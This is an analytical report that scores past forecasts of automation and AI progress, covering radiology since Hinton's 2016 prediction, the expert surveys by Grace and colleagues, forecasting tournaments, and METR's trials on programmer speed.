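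Employment figures are consistent with the majority's forecast. The United States had about 143 million jobs in 2010 and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2022–32*, about 164 million in 2022. Unemployment was nearly 7% when Pew asked the question and below 5% in 2025.

These totals do not strictly answer the question. Suppose automation destroyed 10 million jobs and created 8 million, while population growth and other causes added 15 million. Employment would rise by 13 million, but "yes" would still be the right answer. Nobody has a full count of the jobs AI and robots created. The figures do rule out the future many pessimists described, with masses of people unable to find work by 2025.

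If "no" counts as correct, the group performed poorly. Treating the 48% who said yes as a 48% probability gives a Brier score of 0.48² = 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50%. This is only a rough guide, because Pew did not ask for probabilities. Treating each expert as certain gives a worse average of 0.48, because the 48% who said yes would each get the worst possible score of 1.

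Some experts in the majority were right for doubtful reasons. Many argued that new technology had always created enough jobs in the past, and this held true in these years. Others pointed to things they thought machines could not do. One professor told the Pew Research Center that computers could detect and sort complaints but that "customer service itself is a human problem". Chatbots now do part of that work. William Schrader, who had co-founded an early internet provider, said society would not allow self-driving vehicles to roam freely by 2025, but Waymo's were doing so in several cities by then. The science writer Fred Hapgood made a safer prediction, that people would still wait on tables in medium-quality restaurants.

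The two sides disagreed much less about the technology. The Pew Research Center reported that the vast majority expected AI and robots to be part of many areas of daily life by 2025, and to greatly affect health care, transport, customer service and home maintenance. Customer service had changed considerably by then, but people still did almost all home repairs.

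## Medical scans and the 2016 forecast about radiologists

Frey and Osborne gave no dates for individual occupations, but in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that software would outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later, software reads some kinds of scan as well as most specialists do, yet the United States has more radiologists than in 2016 and hospitals cannot hire enough of them.

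### What Hinton said

Hinton spoke at a conference in Toronto called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he compared a radiologist to "the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff", a cartoon character who has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists in five years (2021), but added that "it might be ten years" (2026).

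The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that software would take over diagnosis from images and his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans doctors would order.

The investor Vinod Khosla made a similar forecast in 2017, saying that radiologists would be obsolete in five years. *An evaluation of information online on artificial intelligence in medical imaging* mentions his forecast and cites studies in which medical students were less likely to consider radiology because of AI.

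### Whether software reads scans better

The prediction came true early for a single finding. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in 2017 a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But a radiologist reading a chest X-ray also has to notice a broken rib or a tumour, and most programs detect only one kind of finding.

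A much broader system appeared in *Science* in September 2026. DAMO RADAR, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba and a hospital in Hangzhou, looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. It learned from CT scans and doctors' reports on them, matching each organ with the relevant part of the report. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that it outperformed 23 of 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients. The three who did slightly better were all senior. In ordinary practice, doctors also know the patient's symptoms, history and blood results.

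Software often does worse in hospitals that didn't supply its training data, because scanners and patients differ. Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points. One radiologist told her about a program that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

DAMO RADAR held up better. Its developers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the software gives a patient with a disease a higher score than a patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. According to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), the average AUC was 0.913 in the developers' own hospital tests and about 0.895 at eight other hospitals, although those hospitals tested fewer conditions.

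General-purpose chatbots have done worse. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and five AI models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of the models, 30%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so its score is weak evidence of how well the best chatbots of late 2026 would do. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 did considerably better on mammograms than an earlier model, but judged it not quite ready for independent clinical use.

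A lack of suitable training data may be part of the problem. Public collections contain few CT and MRI scans, partly because a head scan can reveal the patient's face. AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026) describes a model that learned from a hospital's own routine scans and read brain images better than GPT-5.

Hinton did not say what "better than radiologists" meant, so the timing error depends on the standard.

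| Standard for software | First met | Error against 2021 (years) | Error against 2026 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats radiologists at one finding, in a test | 2017 | −4 | −9 |
| Beats most radiologists at many conditions in one part of the body, in a test | 2026 | +5 | 0 |
| Beats radiologists at all common kinds of scan, in hospitals | Not by late 2026 | At least +5 | At least 0 |

### The Swedish mammography trial

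The best evidence from routine care comes from breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each one. In the other group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The improvement was in invasive cancers rather than "in situ" cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do harm. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light with AI and 1.76 without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

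The interim results showed a 44% cut in reading workload. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* explains that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single radiologist. If the other 10% went to two radiologists, each woman's mammogram was read 1.1 times on average instead of twice, a reduction of 45%. The same article reports a 33.5% reduction in Denmark's national programme.

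The Swedish trial shows that software can replace most second readings of mammograms, but it did not test whether software can replace the first, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of nine studies of software working alone. On average, the software found 73.3% of cancers and correctly cleared 92.4% of healthy women. That means about 76 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 in the Swedish trial. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different populations, but so many extra false alarms would be a serious problem for a screening programme.

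Ciurescu and colleagues also found that accuracy varied greatly between studies and that later studies did not report better results than earlier ones. They recommend that each screening programme test the software locally before using it.

### Radiologists' jobs since 2016

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, an economist told Fortune. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55%, to 400, between 2016 and 2025, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business.

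Headcounts are a weak test of demand, because the number of training posts limits how many radiologists there can be. If demand fell while there was still a shortage, hospitals would have fewer unfilled jobs but just as many radiologists. Vacancies and pay are therefore more informative, and neither suggests falling demand. Mousa reports record-high vacancy rates in 2025 and average pay of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose about 36% over the same period, so radiologists' pay grew roughly 9% after inflation. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025.

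Imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, are also in short supply. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, says the San Francisco Bay Area needs 600 more of them. Hinton's forecast was not about technologists, but hospitals need them to produce the scans that radiologists or software read.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Radiologists also choose how to carry out a scan, discuss results with other doctors and teach. Estimates of how much time this takes differ widely. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averaged two other studies and estimated that performing and interpreting scans takes 66.7% of their time. Software that did all the reading would leave nearly two-thirds of the work by the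 first estimate, but only a third by the second. The remaining share is probably smaller still for radiologists who work from home and rarely speak to patients or colleagues.

The available software does not come close to doing all the reading. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology programs, but about 60% of them dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. Still, one narrow tool saves a Mayo Clinic radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

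Law and insurance also keep a doctor involved. The FDA requires a doctor to read the scan and sign the report unless the software's maker has met a much stricter standard for programs that work alone. The maker must show, for example, that the program will reject images it cannot handle. According to Mousa, many malpractice insurers cover only diagnoses that a doctor has reviewed, because one software fault could harm many patients. A program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor is an exception, and its maker takes on part of the liability.

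Payment rules can also lead doctors to use software that does not help. In 2001 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with computer aid. By 2010 radiologists used such software for about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted it did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

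Demand for scans has meanwhile grown much faster than the number of radiologists. Langlotz reports that the number of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled in a decade. The number of radiologists grew by 10%, so there are now about 80% more of these scans per radiologist.

Reading scans faster can increase demand for them. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. As US hospitals made the same change, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Scanners also became faster in those years, so faster reading was not the only cause.

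### How faster reading can require more radiologists

In an invented example, a hospital group carries out 120,000 scans a year. For each scan, a radiologist spends 10 minutes reading it and 5 minutes on other work, such as a call to the patient's doctor. AI cuts reading time by 30%, about as much as DAMO RADAR did in its test. The last column assumes that doctors order 60% more scans, as they did between 2000 and 2008.

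| | Before AI | With AI, same number of scans | With AI, 60% more scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans per year | 120,000 | 120,000 | 192,000 |
| Reading time per scan | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Other work per scan | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total hours per year | 30,000 | 24,000 | 38,400 |
| Radiologists needed, at 2,000 hours each | 15 | 12 | 19.2 |

AI cuts the total time per scan from 15 minutes to 12, so the group needs three fewer radiologists if the number of scans stays the same. If the number of scans grows by 60%, the group needs about four more radiologists than it did before AI. The break-even point is growth of 25%, because 15 / 12 = 1.25.

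Langlotz made a similar calculation for the whole profession. He estimated the effect of 15 uses of AI on each of radiologists' tasks, relying on his own judgement where he found no published evidence. He predicted that AI would reduce radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. He expects growth in scans to more than offset this, so that radiologists are unlikely to lose jobs.

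Langlotz's own figures do not quite support that. If the number of scans doubles in ten years, it grows by about 41% in five. If hospitals adopted AI as quickly as his central estimate assumes, radiologists would then need 0.67 × 1.41 = 0.94 times as many hours, or about 6% fewer. With his lowest estimate for AI, they would need 21% more, and with his highest, 28% fewer. He does say that his estimates probably assume faster adoption than will happen, and the existing shortage could absorb a small fall in demand.

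### Hinton's correction

In May 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Yet his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if they do little besides analysing images.

In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton explained that his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who did not much like people and only interpreted scans. He admitted that he had overlooked how many more scans doctors would order once reading them became cheaper. He called himself "way early" but still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult cases. He said he did not know whether there would be fewer radiologists.

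Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton has said his timeline was too short by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years moves the date to 2031.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said they could now replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* replies that AI is not ready to do so in any meaningful way. The view that Hinton was early has good support for reading scans, since software has gone from detecting one finding to detecting 146 in nine years. There is much less support for it on jobs, because vacancies and pay for radiologists have risen.

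Even if Hinton's new date is right, his advice on training was bad. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if US programmes had admitted nobody from 2017, the country would have had roughly 5,000 fewer radiologists by 2026. Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that doctors also need to know how to read scans to notice when the software is wrong. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the hospital that helped develop DAMO RADAR, found that junior doctors wrote reports of nearly expert quality with its help but fell back to their old level without it. She wants them to read each scan themselves before they see the software's answer.

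## Surveys and tournaments on AI progress since 2016

In the same year that Hinton gave a date for one job, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would master 32 tasks and four occupations. Many of their dates have now passed. The researchers were about right on how many tasks AI would master by early 2023, but their forecasts did little to identify which ones. In later surveys and tournaments, experts mostly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and language. They overestimated what robots would be able to do and, in a 2025 trial, how much AI would help programmers.

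### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% responded. Respondents were somewhat less senior and less often cited than non-respondents, but neither seniority nor citations made much difference to the forecasts.

The 32 tasks ranged from playing the computer game Angry Birds to writing a bestselling novel. Each researcher saw four, chosen at random, so between 24 and 52 people judged each task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try. Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would want to try, so the forecasts cover technical feasibility rather than products or jobs.

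Some respondents instead estimated when machines would be able to do the whole job of a truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon or AI researcher better and more cheaply than people. The median dates were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for salespeople, 2053 for surgeons and later still for AI researchers.

Every forecast consisted of three points, such as the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The published date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

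### How the forecasts scored after six years

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked in February 2023 which of the survey's 32 tasks AI had done. Levermore counted 10, compared with about 9 implied by the experts' probabilities.

The first version of the analysis gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19. Levermore then changed two verdicts, which raised the score to 0.21, the current figure. The whole increase came from one verdict, on whether AI could explain its moves in computer games to a layperson, which Levermore changed from no to yes. The experts' forecast for this task counted as 10%, so its penalty rose from 0.1² = 0.01 to 0.9² = 0.81, adding 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks. Changing the other verdict, on the game StarCraft, had no effect because the forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 either way.

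Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well. They were certainly close on the overall pace. Their score would have been about 0.26 if they had put every date 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every date 1.5 times closer.

They did much less well at telling the tasks apart. Giving every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored:

10/32 × (1 − 0.28)² + 22/32 × 0.28² = 0.216

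So the 32 expert forecasts were hardly better than giving every task the same probability. The experts' ranking of the tasks had some value, since 4 of the 8 tasks they gave at least a 50% chance had been achieved, compared with 6 of the other 24. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, but that was a single, unlucky shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

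Levermore suspected that the method was unfair to the experts because it rounded most probabilities down to 10% or 50%. Drawing a straight line between each task's stated points gives more exact probabilities, but those score 0.22, so the rounding had not made the experts look less skilled than they were.

Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

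### The ten-year dates

The ten-year period for the survey's forecasts ended in mid-2026. The table shows results for five milestones close to paid work and for the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American university students, which is included as an example of a milestone with a distant forecast date. Because the six milestones were chosen this way, their average does not fairly represent all 32.

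| Milestone | Date with a 50% chance | What happened | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a program that sorts a list | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 | −3 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur, for most texts and major languages | 2024 | Between 2023 and 2025 | −1 to +1 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 in 2023 | −3 |
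| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | No known robot by late 2026 | At least +4 |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Driverless on a few routes since 2025 | Not yet due |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 | −25 |

Whether AI has met the Python milestone depends on how one reads the question. The system was to receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, but Codex's training data included a great many sorting programs. If that disqualifies it, the milestone is much harder, and no ordinary language model can be shown to have met it. The essay milestone is a clearer case, since GPT-4 earned the top grade on the US history exam for advanced high-school students, which includes essays.

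The early successes may have come even earlier than the table suggests, because a task counted as feasible up to a year before any laboratory did it. The same rule makes the laundry forecast harder to refute, because some company could have been able to build a fast enough folding robot but never tried. That is unlikely, since several robotics companies have used laundry folding to advertise their progress.

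The Putnam forecast was the worst of the six. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human scored 90. The researchers were even more cautious about research mathematics, predicting that AI would not routinely find and prove theorems good enough for the top journals until 2059. By late 2026, AI had solved several famous open problems. It is less clear whether AI routinely chooses its own theorems yet, but the remaining gap is far smaller than the 33 years of progress implied by the forecast.

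### How the wording changed the dates

Half the respondents named the year by which a task would have a given chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both questions.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the answers to the two question wordings separately. For the history essay, respondents asked for a year gave a 50% chance by 2023, while those asked for probabilities gave a 25% chance by 2026 and 50% by 2036. The published date of 2026 combines the answers of both groups, even though their 50% dates were 13 years apart. The first group turned out to be right, but nobody could have known in 2016 which wording to trust.

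The effect did not appear for Python code or truck driving, where both wordings gave a 50% chance by 2026. Levermore compared the answers for ten tasks and found that asking for a probability led to a later date in five cases, the same date in three and an earlier date in two.

The gap between tasks and occupations was much larger. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Other respondents, who were asked about every occupation, gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

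One explanation is the order of the questions. Respondents asked about occupations had just given dates for four particular jobs and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's day may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. If so, the later date reflects more thought, but it could also be too late because respondents had difficult jobs in mind. The survey doesn't show which date is more accurate.

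Respondents disagreed more than most of them realised. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to do all tasks in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. When asked how much their view of this date differed from the typical AI researcher's, more than half of those who answered said "not much".

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace and several new colleagues repeated the survey with 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It had moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022. The corresponding date for all occupations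 moved from 2164 to 2116, still about 70 years later than the date for all tasks.

The nearer dates changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022 and 11 had later ones, and the average date moved one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that the researchers could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the new surveys. Respondents had evidently noticed that some of the old predicted dates were passing, but had paid less attention to tasks that AI had already done. In 2022 they predicted that AI would write simple Python code by around 2027, six years after Codex was released, and in 2023 they moved that date only to 2025.

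Asterisk took such mistakes as a sign that the 2016 survey's good result was partly luck. A milder explanation is that respondents read the questions strictly. A researcher could reasonably say that a model trained on thousands of sorting programs had not written one from a description alone. This explanation is weaker for questions about looking up facts or writing essays. Many respondents also probably did not follow progress outside their own specialities.

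The 2023 survey added seven tasks. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, and the same for improving an existing language model by further training. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, could do both by 2026. Respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem only after 2047, which is later than their date for machines being better than people at every task, including mathematics. AI had solved such a problem by 2026, at least 21 years earlier than they expected.

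Grace and colleagues warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide. Their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting, and small changes in the wording of questions still had large effects. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year expected machines to do every task within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities expected it within 34.

### The share of tasks that machines could do

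In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 what percentage of all the tasks that people are paid to do could feasibly be automated. The median answers of the 164 people who completed the survey were 21.5% in 2018, 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028.

Nobody can score the figure for 2023, because there is no agreed list of all paid tasks. The question also gave every unique task the same weight, so driving a truck counted as much as tuning a harp. Weighting tasks by hours worked could give a very different result. Individual answers covered the whole range of possible percentages, so the medians reflected little agreement, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that the answers had little value as numbers. They saw more meaning in the shift over time, since most people gave low percentages for 2018 and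 high ones for 2028.

Four of the survey's questions also tested how careful the respondents were by asking for the probability of near-term events, such as self-driving cars becoming available by the end of 2019 or 2021. Of 157 experts, 41 answered at least one of these questions with 0% or 100%, although complete certainty about such events is hardly ever justified.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

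People who are good at forecasting might predict AI progress better than people who know AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two in a tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants were 89 experts on various global risks and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Over four months they made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and revised their answers, finishing at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

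By mid-2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI's performance on mathematics and language tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the result AI achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
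| MATH: problems from school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY: questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters usually rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before and how fast they have changed. This works well for most political and economic questions but is slow to register a sudden acceleration. All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones.

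The experts' lead on AI also doesn't show that they understood technology better in general. They were too optimistic about climate technology, even more so than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. A general tendency to expect fast progress would explain both the experts' good results on AI and their bad ones on hydrogen.

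Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical member did not beat the two very simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical member's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

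In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, AI policy researcher Brundage (2018) reported something similar on a small scale. His predictions about AI for the year had a Brier score of 0.22. They were most accurate when he could extrapolate from numbers and least accurate when he relied on conversations with a few enthusiastic experts.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, a group of 421 people forecast how AI would do on several measures by the end of the year. Most had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half thought machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2030. They were enthusiasts, so one would expect them to overestimate the pace of progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

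| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's level | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
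| Cybench: problems from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for mathematics and machine-learning research were very close to the actual results, partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened. The model had already scored 24% on FrontierMath, and the organisers added its results to the survey.

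The forecasters overestimated scores on fixing software faults. The same announcement had raised the best score to 71.7%, and many of them reasoned that companies would work hard to reach the maximum score on such a prominent test, but the remaining problems were harder than they expected. They underestimated scores on hacking. Some thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that made their models look dangerous, but the companies published them.

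Epoch AI found the error in revenue the most striking. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, more than a third below the result.

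In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a more aggressive forecast, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. For example, the best model in the scenario solved 85% of SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at a yearly rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

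The group got the 65% figure by averaging the predictions by category. Weighting the 15 numerical predictions equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group considers a less direct sign of progress. By any of these methods, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was much closer to events than a forecast of little change would have been.

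Some forecasts for 2026 were out of date within weeks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. On 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

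On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That beat the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months to go. Stronger models have followed, so the record at the end of the year will almost certainly be above all three medians, which means the experts expected too little progress. The *AI 2027* scenario, which implied a horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by then, seems to have forecast far too much.

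### Test scores and programmers' speed

A model that can do a two-hour task in a test doesn't necessarily save a programmer two hours. METR tested this in early 2025 in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools.

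The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. METR also consulted economists, who predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning researchers, who predicted 38%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. They had watched code appear quickly, and may have paid less attention to the time they spent waiting for it, checking it and fixing it. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, often after years of work, so AI had less room to help them than it would have had with a beginner.

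The trial was small, and the data are compatible with a slowdown of between 2% and 39%. It provides little information about unfamiliar code or new projects, but it is good evidence that the expected time saving did not exist for experienced developers in early 2025.

A smaller METR study later that year helps explain the difference from test scores. An AI agent attempted 18 tasks from two projects of the same kind. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of the solutions that METR's staff examined was ready to use. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few tests and untidy code. The solutions that passed would have counted as successes on a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, which uses only automatic tests.

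METR began a new trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now appeared to be 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough that a small slowdown was possible. Many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where AI helped most. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much.

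Surveys suggest much larger gains. According to the AI Futures Project, the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. The staff had better models than the developers in METR's first trial, and much of their work may suit AI better. But they were judging their own speed, and the developers in that trial misjudged theirs by about 40 percentage points.

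## The errors that recur in timing and scope

Most forecasts that gave a date for automation have been too early, but by very different amounts. Experts were nearly right about when computers would track aircraft or search legal texts, but the home robots they expected are decades overdue. Their dates for language and reasoning were also decades too early until the 2010s, and have often been too late since. Errors of scope mostly come from assuming that automating one task means automating the whole job, or that a system that succeeds in one favourable setting will succeed everywhere.

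### Twenty-four forecasts compared

The table contains forecasts that meet four conditions:

- An expert, an expert panel or a company made the forecast.
- It concerns work that machines would do, not the number of jobs that would disappear.
- It names a year no later than 2026.
- The event either happened at a known time or has clearly not happened.

No person, panel or survey supplies more than a third of the rows. The rows were chosen to cover a range of tasks, not at random, so small differences between groups mean little. The table excludes forecasts for years after 2026 because most of them are still open. This also leaves out forecasts that came true early, such as the 2050 date for the Putnam competition.

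| Kind of task | Forecaster | Task | Stage | Forecast date | Outcome | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and reasoning | Dostert, 1954 | Translate important kinds of text | Commercial service | 1959 | 1970s | +11 to +20 |
| Language and reasoning | Simon and Newell, 1957 | Beat the world chess champion | Technical feasibility | 1967 | 1997 | +30 |
| Language and reasoning | Simon and Newell, 1957 | Prove an important new theorem | Demonstration | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest | At least +29 |
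| Language and reasoning | RAND panel, 1964 | Translate with correct grammar | Technical feasibility | 1975–1979 | About 2016 | +37 to +41 |
| Language and reasoning | RAND panel, 1964 | Score above 150 on IQ tests | Technical feasibility | 1990 | Not before the 2020s | At least +30 |
| Language and reasoning | Hinton, 2016 | Read scans better than radiologists | Technical feasibility | 2021 | 2026, for one part of the body | +5 |
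| Language and reasoning | AI researchers, 2016 | Translate as well as a fluent amateur | Technical feasibility | 2024 | 2023–2025 | −1 to +1 |
| Language and reasoning | AI researchers, 2016 | Write simple Python code | Technical feasibility | 2024 | 2021 | −3 |
| Language and reasoning | AI researchers, 2016 | Write a good high-school history essay | Technical feasibility | 2026 | 2023 | −3 |
| Records and signals | RAND panel, 1964 | Track all aircraft | Widespread use | 1974 | 1975 | +1 |
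| Records and signals | RAND panel, 1964 | Link stores directly to banks | Commercial service | 1974–1975 | 1974 | About 0 |
| Records and signals | RAND panel, 1964 | Search legal texts | Commercial service | 1975–1979 | 1973 | −6 to −2 |
| Home | RAND panel, 1964 | Do housework and similar services | Widespread use | 1988 | Not by 2026 | At least +38 |
| Home | Engelberger, 1982 | Give general help around the house | Commercial service | 1990s | First deliveries planned for 2026 | At least +27 |
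| Home | Cabet, 1984 | Work in 4 to 5 million US homes | Widespread use | 1990 | After 2005 | More than +15 |
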